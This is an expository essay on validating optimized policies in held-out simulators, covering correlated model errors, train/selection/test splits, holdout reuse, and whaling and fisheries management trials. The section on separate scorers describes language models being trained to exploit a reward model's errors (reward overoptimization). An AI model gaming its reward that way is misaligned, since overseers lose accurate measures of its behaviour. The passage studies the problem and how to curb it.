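A builder who fits equations to tax records may miss the timing of bonuses, while one who interviews payroll managers may get the timing right but misjudge how many hours people work. Differences like this reduce the errors that two simulators share. Switching programming language or hiring a different team has less effect, unless it changes what the builders find difficult.

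It is unclear how far down the table real methods go. Littlewood and colleagues note that Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation between methods from Knight and Leveson's data. Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in another data set, but those data came from a rather contrived experiment.

A different method can also be less accurate. If method B got every behaviour wrong with probability 0.7, its covariance with A would be zero, yet H would have T's flaw 70% of the time, compared with 66% for a second simulator built by method A. This is another reason to check a candidate's accuracy before valuing it for being different.

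### Family trees of climate models

Climate scientists have the same difficulty with the dozens of models that research institutes maintain. In *Climate model genealogy* (2011), Masson and Knutti grouped models by how similar their simulated temperature and rainfall were. Models from the same institute landed on neighbouring branches of the resulting tree, and so did models from different institutes that used versions of the same atmosphere component.

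Pennell and Reichler, in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models* (2011), estimated that a set of 24 models was equivalent to between 7.5 and 9 independent ones, depending on the method. They compared each model's simulation with the observed climate of the twentieth century and examined how the models' errors were correlated. Models from different institutes also resembled one another, so keeping one model from each institute would not have produced an independent set.

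Newer statistical work includes the dependence between models in the forecast. *Combining interdependent climate model outputs in CMIP5* (2020) estimates a covariance matrix for the models, which accounts for similarities between models from separate groups that result from shared modelling strategies.

Measuring shared errors this way requires observations to compare the models with. Climate scientists have long records of temperature and rainfall, but someone comparing two tax simulators has only a few reforms to check against, and economists may disagree about what each one did.

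In climate science, the closest equivalent to a held-out simulator is a new generation of models. Researchers look for an *emergent constraint*, a relationship across models between something we can measure today and something we want to predict, such as how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. They find one in an older generation and check whether it holds in the next. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) warns that this may not be a fully independent test if the institutes reuse much of their old code. In the case it discusses, the older relationships predicted less well in the newer models. Many institutes were rewriting their cloud components at the time, which made the newer models a more independent check on anything that depends on clouds.

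A simulator can therefore be independent of T for one question and not for another. If H and T inherited the same labour market model from an earlier simulator, but H has a new model of tax avoidance, testing a policy on H can reveal that it exploits T's model of avoidance. The test is much less likely to reveal that the policy exploits the shared labour market model.

### People played by language models

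A designer can train a dialogue policy on customers played by one company's language model and test it on customers played by another company's. Both companies trained their models on much the same internet text, even though they may share no staff or code. Researchers have recently measured how often such models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Twenty models also rated how well a résumé fits a job, a task closer to the judgements that simulated people make. Measured against human ratings, the errors of models from different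 companies had a correlation of about 0.65, and the correlation was barely higher for models from the same company.

The most relevant measurement for simulated people is in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), because it treats the most common human answer as the right one. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted an error whenever a model disagreed with the most common label. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of their errors on those pairs, the models saw a contradiction where most people had not, so they also tended to err in the same direction.

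Kohli converts the correlations into an effective number of independent votes. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of φ, it is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With nine models and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Panels of people scored between 4.0 and 5.8 across three data sets.

The same numbers give a rough counterpart to the 0.66. If two models have the same error rate p, the probability that one errs on an item the other got wrong is p + φ(1 − p). Kohli's models were wrong about 32% of the time on average, which makes this probability about 0.59. If their errors overlapped as much when they played customers, then when a policy exploited one model's misjudgement, the other model would be wrong in the same place more than half the time.

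The models' forecasts are even more alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Pooling many models does not help much. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among fifteen models scored 84% on legal questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, because models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

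Using different models still gives more independent answers than rerunning the same one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared the two approaches on rough numerical estimates. Thirty answers from one small model were typically equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models were equivalent to 1.65. A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, though the sample was small and exploratory.

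None of these studies had a model play a customer through a whole conversation or a taxpayer through a working life. Role-play might bring out differences that short questions don't, or it might bring out a common politeness that makes the models' errors more alike. Several of the models are also at least a year old. The link Kim and colleagues found between accuracy and correlation gives little reason to expect newer models to be more independent, but someone would have to measure it.

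For a dialogue policy, it is practical to measure how much two language models that simulate customers share errors. The tester gives the same few hundred situations to both models and to real customers, records where each model's responses differ from the customers', and correlates the differences. If the correlation is high, a different kind of simulator, such as one with handwritten rules or a model fitted to recorded conversations, is likely to add more to the test than a third company's language model would.

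### Simulators written by the same AI system

AI systems can also write the simulator itself. A designer who asks one for a second tax simulator may have it the same day, and so may be tempted to treat it as another team's work.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment, this time with AI models as the programmers. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five coding tools and asked each for a version in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and went on to the million test cases. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

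Most of the errors came from one geometry calculation. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that encloses them. Many AI programmers instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. They made this mistake in all three languages and with several of the tools.

Twenty-one of the 48 programs failed at least once. Among these, 34 of the 52 pairs built with the same coding tool (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs. Using different tools lowered this share only slightly, to 87 of 158 pairs (55%).

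These programs had a detailed specification and a right answer. A request for a tax simulator leaves far more open, so the AI system has to decide details such as what happens in a tie, who moves first and whether workers can change the date of their pay. If one AI system writes both T and H, it may well make many of these decisions the same way. Edmonds and Hales could trace a misleading result to the treatment of ties because their two new programs settled ties differently from the original. If a single AI system had written all three, they might have settled ties the same way, leaving no discrepancy to investigate.

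Voting still helped, as it had in 1986. Ron and colleagues formed every possible trio of programs and found that majority voting cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. But if Littlewood and Miller's model applies here, a designer would do better to give the AI programmers different theories of behaviour to implement than to ask for the same simulator again.

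### Does agreement between false models count as evidence?

Every simulator simplifies, so it is inaccurate in some respects. It isn't obvious why agreement between several inaccurate models should support a conclusion, and philosophers and biologists have argued about this for decades.

The biologist Richard Levins defended relying on agreement between models in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). An ecologist who derives a result from one model can't tell whether it comes from the biology or from a simplification that made the mathematics manageable. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all lead to the same result, it probably doesn't depend on the details of any one model. He called such a result a robust theorem and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of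 independent lies". As an example, he used three different models to derive the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve to live in a broad range of conditions.

In a 1993 critique of Levins's paper, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that agreement among models is hard to interpret when all of them are known to be false. If at least one model is known to be true, whatever they all imply must be true. If none is, it is unclear why their agreement would be evidence, since it may result from a shared feature that doesn't correspond to anything in nature. Orzack and Sober also doubted that models with a common assumption are independent in the sense Levins needed.

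Levins replied the same year by splitting each model into a common core and a variable part. If the core yields the result with every admissible variable part, the result depends on the core alone. Observation is then needed to determine whether the core is true. Michael Weisberg developed this answer in *Robustness Analysis* (2006), where the conclusion is that the result will follow if the core describes the world correctly and nothing interferes. For a tax that passes in both T and H, the conclusion would be that it works if people respond as both simulators assume.

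The usefulness of agreement between models depends on how much of the models the tests have varied. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni argued in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010) that economists often make progress by replacing an assumption and checking whether the result holds, because many of their assumptions are there only to make the equations solvable. If the result stays the same, it didn't depend on the assumption that was replaced. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova replied in *Buyer Beware* (2011) that economists rarely replace all of these assumptions. Some unrealistic ones stay in every model, so agreement between the models can't show that the result doesn't depend on them.

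Jonah Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), argues that a second test adds evidence if it would probably have come out differently under some rival explanation of the first result. He uses this standard in place of independence. When the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from pollen jiggling in water, one explanation was that they were alive. Repeating the experiment with more pollen would not have ruled this out. He tried powdered rock, which is not alive, and it jiggled too.

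Applying Schupbach's standard to the alternating tax means checking what else could explain its score of 90 in T. One possibility is that the simulated high earners could not delay a bonus. A simulator whose high earners can delay one tests that explanation, even if its builders trained at the same university as T's. Ten simulators without the option would all agree that the tax collects 90, but their agreement would not test the explanation.

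## Dividing simulators between training, selection and final test

Simulator H, whose high earners can delay a bonus, is a good test of the alternating tax only if the designer hasn't already used it to shape the tax. Suppose the designer runs ten draft schedules in H, drops the nine that lose revenue there and reports the tenth. The designer has used H to choose the policy, so part of the policy's score in H comes from that choice. Statisticians avoid this problem by dividing their data before the work starts, and a designer can divide simulators similarly.

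### Who may see what

Designers search for a policy in one or more training simulators. They usually produce several candidates because they try different random seeds, reward formulas and stopping points. They compare the candidates in a *selection simulator*, V, and test only the chosen policy in the held-out simulator, H.

Machine learning divides data in the same way. A program fits its parameters to training data, its developers compare versions on validation data, and they report the chosen version's accuracy on test data that neither step used. The chosen version's validation score tends to be too high, for the same reason as the best score in T. The excess is usually smaller because the developers choose among a handful of versions rather than billions of settings.

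| Use of the simulator | What the designers may see | How often they may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Training (T) | The code, the scores and how each simulated person behaves | Without limit |
| Selection (V) | The scores of a short list of candidates | A number of times agreed in advance |
| Final test (H) | Nothing until they hand over the policy, then the result | Once |

Before the test, the designers must give whoever runs H the finished policy and the code that connects it to H. For example, if T outputs income yearly and H outputs it quarterly, the code must convert one into the other, and a designer who writes that conversion after seeing a score has a second chance to tune the policy. The two sides also write down the baseline, the scoring formula, the pass mark and what they will do if the policy fails.

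The tester keeps H's code and scores away from the designers and logs every run, including crashes and informal trials, with the date, the policy and what the designers learned. If a policy fails because someone entered tax rates as percentages where H uses fractions, the tester can reasonably correct the mistake and rerun the policy, but readers should know that this happened.

Most of the tax simulators discussed so far are already public, so the tester cannot keep them secret. The tester can still keep any changes to them private, such as a bonus-delay option added to *ABIDES-Economist* and the parameters that set how many people use it.

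### How repeated use wears out a test

H can lose its value even if nobody trains on it. Suppose that one in twenty of a team's flawed policies passes in H because H has a matching flaw, and that the team revises and resubmits after each failure. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty flawed policies passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A team that learns from its failures will probably get a flawed policy to pass sooner.

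How much the team can learn depends on how much the tester reveals. If the tester replies only "pass" or "fail", and the team revises by a fixed method and stops at the first pass, twenty submissions are equivalent to testing up to twenty policies chosen in advance, because the team only continues after a fail. If the tester gives scores to three digits, each submission has up to a thousand possible replies, so the number of policies the team might try next grows up to a thousandfold each time. The team can then adapt its policy to H in great detail.

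*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed that using a holdout to select attributes can inflate a classifier's score on that holdout. The researchers generated data with thousands of random attributes and random labels, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that seemed to predict the label in both the training data and the holdout, then built a classifier from the best 500. The classifier scored about 63% on the holdout, although the analyst had used the holdout only to select attributes.

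Their remedy is to let the analyst query the holdout only through a program. For each question, the program compares the answer from the training data with the answer from the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, which tells the analyst almost nothing new about the holdout. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added and deducts from a fixed budget, which can be larger when the holdout contains more observations. In the same experiment, the program correctly reported an accuracy of about 50%.

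A test can also remain useful after heavy reuse. Researchers had compared image classifiers on the same ImageNet pictures for years before Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new pictures by the original procedure for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new pictures, but the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, and the better classifiers led by slightly more than before. If years of reuse had caused the fall, the newest classifiers should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues thought it more likely that the new pictures were slightly harder.

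ImageNet's test has 50,000 images, so it takes many comparisons to learn its quirks. A simulator may have only a few dozen behavioural rules, and a single informative failure can reveal which rule matters. For example, a designer who learns that the alternating tax lost revenue in H will immediately guess why.

Selective reporting also distorts a test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its language models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. Publishing only the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even if every vote is honest. With a complete log, readers could see how many versions were tested.

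### Leaving out each simulator in turn

A designer with only a few simulators may not want to reserve one for a single run. *Rotation* uses each simulator for both training and testing. Suppose separate teams have built simulators A, B, C and D. The designer trains one policy in B, C and D and tests it in A, trains another in A, C and D and tests it in B, and so on. This gives four policies, each tested in a simulator it was not trained in.

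These scores measure the training method, and only indirectly the policy the designer wants to use, which is normally a fifth one trained in all four simulators. To rely on rotation, the designer has to assume that this policy would do about as well in a new simulator as the other four did. Statisticians make a similar assumption when they leave out a tenth of their data at a time, which is usually harmless because the remaining nine tenths are much like the whole. But leaving out one simulator in four can remove the only one in which people avoid tax.

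Suppose high earners can delay a bonus in D but not in the other three simulators, and the search maximizes the lowest score across its training simulators. The search chooses the constant rate when D is in the training set, but when D is left out it chooses the alternating tax, which does badly in D. The designer should report each of the four results separately, because their average would make this look like a mild weakness and hide the fact that the method depends on having a simulator like D.

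Simulators with a common ancestor should be held out of training together, grouped into families as climate models are. If a designer changes the reward formula after seeing the results and then repeats the rotation of held-out simulators, all four simulators have been used for selection.

Rotating among four simulators requires four extra training runs, which take little compute in a program like EconoJax but a lot in one where a language model plays every worker.

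### Whether to train in an extra simulator or save it

A designer who obtains a new simulator can also add it to training for good. The invented tax example shows what this achieves. A schedule that moves x percentage points from odd years to even years collects 60 + x from a high earner in T and 60 − x in H. If the search maximizes a weighted average, with weight w on T and 1 − w on H, the score is

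w(60 + x) + (1 − w)(60 − x) = 60 + (2w − 1)x.

If w is above one half, the search still moves the full 30 points and ends at the alternating tax. With equal weights, every schedule scores 60, so the search cannot rank them. A search that maximizes the lower of the two scores chooses x = 0, the constant rate. Adding a simulator can therefore remove a flaw only if the search gives that simulator enough weight.

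The designer then has no unseen simulator left. The new policy can't exploit T's assumption that bonuses stay where they are, but it may exploit an error that T and H share. For example, real high earners might take the bonus in company shares, which neither simulator allows for. Economists who fit an interest-rate rule to all the available models at once also have no unseen model left to test it on.

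A test is worth running only if someone would act on a failure. If the treasury is willing to keep the constant rate when the new schedule fails, saving H for the test could prevent a serious mistake. If the law requires a new schedule by January regardless of the result, H is more useful in training. The choice also depends on how much H differs from T. A rewrite of T with different settings is a sensible addition to training, but a simulator based on a different theory of behaviour is usually more useful as a test, because designers rarely have a second one.

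After the test, the designers can train on H. This may produce a better policy, but the old test result doesn't apply to it. They have to test the new policy on another simulator or say that it is untested.

### Separate scorers in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers often check an optimized result with a model that the optimizer did not use. Many researchers train a language model with a *reward model*, a program that predicts which of two replies people would prefer. Training can raise the language model's predicted score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, much as optimizing a tax policy can exploit mistakes in its simulator.

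Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let one large reward model stand in for people and called it the gold model. It labelled pairs of replies, and they trained smaller proxy models on the labels. As they optimized replies against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. When the optimizer simply picked the best of n replies, the gold score followed the curve

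R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selection has moved the replies from the original model's, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and optimizing beyond that point does harm.

A designer can look for a similar peak with a selection simulator, V, by saving the policy at regular intervals during training and keeping the version that scores best in V. If V shares errors with the training simulator, T, the policy's score in V may peak after its true performance does. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem because they defined the gold model as the truth.

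In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used several reward models to score replies during training. Models that gave similar scores to ordinary replies could give different scores to optimized ones. Combining their scores reduced exploitation, and did so more when the models came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in the final stage of training. Some exploitation survived in every case because all the models in a group could make the same error, and the same limit applies to adding simulators to training.

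Some developers of AI assistants now reserve a simulated user for testing. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained one simulated user on recorded conversations and made it available for training assistants. They built another, for testing only, from conversations in a different period with different assistants. They also used different judges for each stage, with two open models giving rewards during training and three other companies' models scoring the results on a benchmark. Both simulated users were built from WildChat records, so any peculiarity of WildChat's users could appear in both.

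Chemists use a similar check when they search for new drug molecules with a model that predicts whether a molecule will be active. In *On Failure Modes in Molecule Generation and Optimization*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) split the data in half and trained the model that guides the search on one half. They trained one control model on the same half with a different random seed and another on the other half. During the search, the guiding model's score rose above both controls' scores, which suggested that the search was exploiting quirks of that model and its training data.

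Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) disputed this in *Explaining and avoiding failures modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*. They blamed the predictive models, not the search, and found that with better predictive models the generated molecules also scored well on the controls. The same objection applies to a policy test. If T and H disagree about ordinary policies as much as about the learned one, a gap between the learned policy's scores in T and H is poor evidence that training exploited T. The tester can check for this by running a few ordinary policies in both simulators.

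### Where the comparison with test data breaks down

Test data are observations of the world. If a test photograph is labelled "cat" and a classifier calls it a dog, the classifier has made a mistake, unless the photograph is one of the few with a wrong label. If a tax loses revenue in simulator H, the tax may be bad or H may be inaccurate. Testing on more photographs brings the measured accuracy closer to the true accuracy for photographs of that kind, but running H more times does not correct its errors.

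This also limits how much the reusable holdout helps with simulators. Its noise prevents an analyst from learning the chance features of a particular sample. New random seeds already do that for a simulator, but they leave H's behavioural rules unchanged. A designer who asks often enough can still infer those rules from noisy answers, so it is safer to answer fewer questions.

Simulators are also scarce. Suppose that n simulators could be drawn at random from a large population of reasonable ones, which is a generous assumption, and that a policy passed in all of them. At 95% confidence, the fraction p of the population in which it would fail could still be as high as the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This upper limit is 63% for three simulators, and bringing it below 5% would take 59.

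Nobody can draw a random sample of reasonable simulators, because no list of them exists. The available simulators reflect what researchers found interesting, could afford to build and had data for. The real world isn't a member of that population either. Developers who test a model on photographs can hope that future photographs will resemble the test set because both come from the same source, but there is no such reason to expect real taxpayers to behave like those in a typical simulator.

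One advantage of a simulator over a set of photographs is that the tester can change it and run it again. If the alternating tax fails in H, the tester can switch off the delay option and see whether the failure disappears.

Fisheries scientists have worked with these limits for decades. In *management strategy evaluation* (MSE), they choose a rule for setting catch limits by testing candidate rules on simulated fish stocks. *An updated roadmap for MSE development* (Carruthers, 2024) describes simulations of a fishery's future as stress tests rather than forecasts, and compares them to the simulated flying conditions used to train pilots.

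### The whaling commission's trials

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) developed an early and unusually thorough version of this practice. In the early 1980s it decided to pause commercial whaling, partly because scientists could not calculate safe catch limits with existing methods. Hammond and Donovan (2024) report that the commission adopted a new rule, the Revised Management Procedure, in 1994 after eight years of development, but had not put it into effect.

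Five research teams wrote competing management procedures for the International Whaling Commission and tested them on a common set of simulated whale populations. The commission's Scientific Committee chose Justin Cooke's procedure. The secretariat keeps the program that runs these trials and gives it to outside researchers. In *Some Lessons from Implementing Management Procedures*, Butterworth (2008) recommends separating the people who code the simulations from those who use them to test rules. He notes that an international body can do this fairly easily, because its secretariat can write or oversee the code while scientists from member states submit rival rules. A single country often has too few specialists to fill both roles separately.

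The core of Cooke's procedure, the Catch Limit Algorithm, needs only past catches and occasional survey estimates of the number of whales. Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder (2006), in *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm*, set out how it works. It first fits a simple population model to the data. Let P be the current number of whales, D that number as a fraction of the number before whaling, and μ a measure of how fast the population can grow. For any values of these three, the internal catch limit is

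L = 0 if D ≤ 0.54, and L = 3μ(D − 0.54)P if D > 0.54.

For example, with 10,000 whales, D = 0.7 and μ = 0.02, the limit is 96 whales a year. Because the data never determine these values exactly, the algorithm calculates a probability distribution for L and sets the actual catch at a chosen percentile. The commission uses about the 40th percentile, just below the median, so greater uncertainty leads to a smaller catch. The algorithm also treats the surveys as much less precise than they are, multiplying their variances by sixteen, so that a single misleading survey has little effect.

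Tuning and testing are partly separate in these trials. The scientists tune the algorithm on one trial, T1-D1, which has a nearly untouched population that grows slowly. They adjust the percentile until the median population reaches a target after 100 years, such as 72% of the number the environment can support. They then run the algorithm in the other trials without adjusting it again. In some of these, the surveys overstate the population by 50%, the recorded catches are half the true ones, or half of all the whales die in a disaster about once every fifty years.

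Most of these trials vary the settings of one population model, but that model differs in structure from the one inside the algorithm. Hill, Watters and colleagues (2007), in *Model uncertainty in the ecosystem approach to fisheries*, point out that the algorithm's model leaves out age and sex, while the trial models include both and sometimes geography. The algorithm therefore can't do well in these trials merely by containing the same equations as the model it is tested on.

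A shared tuning trial also makes it easier to compare rules fairly. A rule that catches fewer whales will nearly always look safer, so the rules should be equally cautious in one trial before they are compared in others. Punt and Breiwick did this in *A framework for evaluating Strike Limit Algorithms* (2002) when they compared a constant catch with a more elaborate rule. They chose the constant catch so that both rules left about the same median population in one trial, then compared the rules in the other trials.

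Under the three-way division, the whaling trials were selection simulators, because the teams knew what was in them and could revise their procedures in response. In October 1993, the National Marine Fisheries Service, the United States fisheries agency, arranged a separate scientific review of the procedure. The reviewers considered the trials the committee had already run and the reasoning behind the procedure. Such a review can find a doubtful assumption, but a run in an unseen simulator could also have shown how relying on that assumption would affect the whales.

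Punt and Breiwick later came closer to a fresh test by running a rule developed for the bowhead whales of the Bering, Chukchi and Beaufort Seas in a new kind of model that tracks each whale individually. In most of their fourteen trials the population was down to about 300 animals, so a few chance deaths could matter a great deal. The bowhead rule performed adequately in many trials but not all, while a simpler rule, based on a formula from American marine mammal protection, met the conservation aims in every one. The failures don't prove that the bowhead rule had exploited its earlier models, because it was never meant for such small populations. Punt had also developed the bowhead rule himself, so the new model did not come from an independent team.

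Aldrin and colleagues found that the 100-year tuning trial was too short to show the algorithm's long-term results. They ran three versions, tuned to leave 72%, 66% and 60% of the whales after 100 years, for 300 years each. The populations ended at 76%, 74% and 73%. They had still been growing at 100 years, so most of the difference between the versions was temporary, which more 100-year trials would not have revealed.

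The committee designs further trials before anyone applies the procedure to a particular whale population. For Bryde's whales, IWC scientists considered one hypothesis in which two stocks live in separate areas and another in which they mix. The committee ranks each hypothesis as highly, moderately or barely plausible, and defaults to moderately plausible if it can't agree. It discards the barely plausible trials. A variant of the procedure must meet the full conservation standard in the highly plausible trials and a lower standard in the moderately plausible ones. The ranking replaces the probabilities that a random sample would have supplied.

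### Reference and robustness sets in fisheries

Scientists who manage other fisheries usually divide their simulators into two groups. *Tips and tricks in designing management procedures* (Rademeyer, Plagányi and Butterworth, 2007) defines the *reference set* as the models that are both highly plausible and important to the result. Designers tune and compare their rules on this set. The *robustness set* covers a wider range of possibilities that are less likely or matter less.

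The reference set for South African hake had 24 models, covering every combination of two assumptions about natural deaths, three about which of two hake species made up the early catches, and four about how well the stock reproduces when it is small. The team also drew up 28 robustness tests, ran each with a constant catch, and set aside those whose results closely resembled the reference set's to save time.

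This shortcut carries some risk because a constant catch doesn't respond to new data, so two models that look alike under it may still affect a responsive rule differently. Rademeyer and colleagues recommend running the final choice through every robustness test, including those set aside earlier.

The robustness set serves partly as a final test, but designers often use it for selection as well. Carruthers recommends using it to choose between rules that perform similarly in the reference set. Butterworth writes that in South Africa the robustness results had been examined only qualitatively, mainly to check that the stock did not fare dramatically worse. Without a pass mark, decision-makers can always judge a disappointing result good enough.

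Fisheries bodies have been stricter about timing. Butterworth describes a series of deadlines, first for the data, then for the models and finally for testing the rules, with no return to an earlier stage. Fishing companies and conservation groups argue over the reference set of models because it largely determines catches for the next few years. The companies favor models that allow more fishing soon, while the conservation groups favor models that give more weight to the long term. If they could reopen the argument after the results came in, either side could object to any model that counted against its preferred rule. In practice the deadline for the models often slips, which leaves too little time to test the rules. Carruthers calls the cut-off dates "data guillotines" and adds a review of the code by an outside expert.

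*Management strategy evaluation* (Punt, Butterworth and colleagues, 2014) lists many of these practices as guidelines. It recommends separate reference and robustness sets, plausibility ranks, and minimum standards that eliminate poor rules immediately. The list doesn't include keeping a model hidden from the designers for a final test. A regional fisheries body could add this step cheaply by asking a group that has submitted no rule to build one more model.

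Most reference sets vary the settings of one basic model. Hill and colleagues describe a workshop where the commission that manages Antarctic krill instead used two separate ecosystem models to test six options for dividing the krill catch between areas. The models differed in how many predators they included, how a shortage of krill affected those predators and how the predators competed. Nobody had optimized the options in either model, so exploitation of a model's errors was less of a concern than it is for a learned policy. Hill and colleagues thought the exercise was better suited to ruling out bad options than to choosing among good ones.

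Many models in a large reference set can share the same error. Neubauer (2025), in *Review of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission bigeye tuna management procedure*, examined a rule that its designers had tuned on 72 models, with a target of a 60% chance that the stock would be healthy and not overfished within about fifteen years. Neubauer reproduced the simulations closely, but not exactly, and ran them for longer. The rule met its target, but after 2040 it led to overfishing and a depleted stock.

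All 72 models used the same record of catch rates, which gave them nearly identical histories of how many young fish joined the stock. All of them also assumed that several poor years had ended and that three average years followed. Neubauer suspects that the rule was tuned too closely to this one sequence, and found that tuning it to later targets led to progressively more cautious settings. He recommends using alternative catch-rate records next time, and treats most of his proposals as refinements that don't require replacing the rule now.

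According to the guidelines of Punt and colleagues, if a set of models is broad enough, information that arrives after the rule takes effect should usually narrow the range of possibilities, not widen it. In South Africa, managers may depart from a recommended catch in exceptional circumstances, chiefly when a stock moves outside the range that the simulations covered. Butterworth reports that this had happened more often than predicted, and explains that the models draw on how stocks behaved in the past. Neubauer cites a later case in which managers suspended the rule for South African anchovy after a recent survey that had dominated the simulations turned out to be biased.

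Some scientists have suggested widening the range of models to allow for more surprises. Butterworth objects that the resulting rules would permit smaller catches, and that fishing companies would reject them because nobody can say how much wider the range should be. He would accept more frequent exceptions in return for a rule that everyone agrees to follow.

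## Running and scoring a policy in a simulator it was not trained in

To run a policy in H, someone first has to *port* it, which means writing the code that translates H's observations for the policy and the policy's actions for H. Mistakes in this code can give a good policy a very low score.

### Translating inputs, actions and time steps

Economists have a general method for porting interest-rate rules, which tell a central bank what interest rate to set. Wieland, Cwik and colleagues (2012), in *A New Comparative Approach to Macroeconomic Modeling and Policy Analysis*, built an archive of macroeconomic models that can all run the same rule. Leaving out time subscripts and random shocks, each model m in the archive has three sets of equations:

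g(z) = 0, h_m(z, x_m) = 0, f_m(x_m) = 0.

The equations f_m and their variables x_m are the original builders' description of households and firms. The equations h_m calculate the common variables z, such as the annualized interest rate and year-on-year inflation, from the model's own variables. The policy rule g uses only z, so it is the same in every model. To add a model, a researcher removes its original policy rule, writes a new h_m and leaves f_m unchanged. Other ports can likewise translate what the policy reads and does, but they shouldn't change how the simulated people behave.

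It is easy to get units wrong when moving a policy between simulators. Taylor and Wieland (2012), in *Surprising Comparative Properties of Monetary Models*, took an interest-rate rule that Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters had estimated with quarterly rates and converted it to annualized rates. The rule responds to inflation and to the *output gap*, the difference between what the economy produces and an estimate of its potential. Each point of output gap immediately raises the interest rate by about 0.24 points when rates are quarterly and 0.97 points when they are annualized. The coefficient on inflation stays at 0.39, because annualizing multiplies inflation and the interest rate by the same amount. Copying the quarterly coefficients into an annualized model would therefore keep the response to inflation correct but make the response to the output gap about a quarter as strong as it should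 be.

Two models can also use the same name for different quantities. In Smets and Wouters's model, potential output is what the economy would produce if prices adjusted freely, and it moves with many economic shocks. In an older model by Taylor, it follows a trend. A rule that responds to the output gap, the difference between actual and potential output, therefore responds to different things in the two models. Taylor and Wieland also tested rules that respond to output growth relative to trend, which the models define the same way.

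A simulator's time step and the policy's decision interval are separate settings. In one task in *UniLab* (2026), a system for training robots, the physics advances in steps of 0.01 seconds and the policy acts every 0.02 seconds. A held-out simulator could use a shorter physics step, but the policy should still act every 0.02 seconds. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns that mismatched control frequencies can make a policy unstable. Similarly, a policy trained to set taxes once a year should not be called every quarter.

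The robot benchmark *X2Real* (2026) puts the conversions into a single adapter, and its test settings specify when to call the policy and how to carry out its actions. Only the scoring program can read the simulator's full internal state. Similarly, a tax policy under test should receive only the income people report, even if H also records the income they hide.

The scoring formula may need adjusting as well. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues compared learned strategies for booking a flight with recordings of older systems talking to real people. Their score deducted a point for every system action, but many of the recorded conversations went on to cover hotels and rental cars. They cut each recording off at the first flight offer, because otherwise the learned strategies would have scored better just for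 having less to do.

### Checking the port with known policies

The tester can check a port by running the baseline, and any other well-understood policies, in both simulators. *LibSignal* (Mei, Lei and colleagues, 2022) did this for traffic signals in SUMO and CityFlow, using three hand-written *controllers*, policies that decide when the lights change. Under one of them, MaxPressure, the average car trip on a four-by-four network from Hangzhou took 365 seconds in CityFlow and 255 in SUMO. After calibration, the SUMO average was 350.

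Mei and colleagues stopped SUMO's drivers from changing route during a trip. This made the simulators easier to compare, but it altered the drivers' behaviour, which a port should leave alone. A signal policy that works only if drivers never look for another route could now pass in both simulators. When baseline results differ, the tester should find and correct any wrong units or missing roads, but keep differences in how the simulators model people's behaviour.

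Genuine disagreements between simulators can be large. Levin, Wieland and Williams (2001), in *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, ran one rule, fitted to United States data, in four models and raised the interest rate unexpectedly by one percentage point. The effect on output peaked after one to four quarters and the effect on inflation after three to nine, depending on the model. Tuning the models until these delays matched would have removed much of the difference that made them worth comparing.

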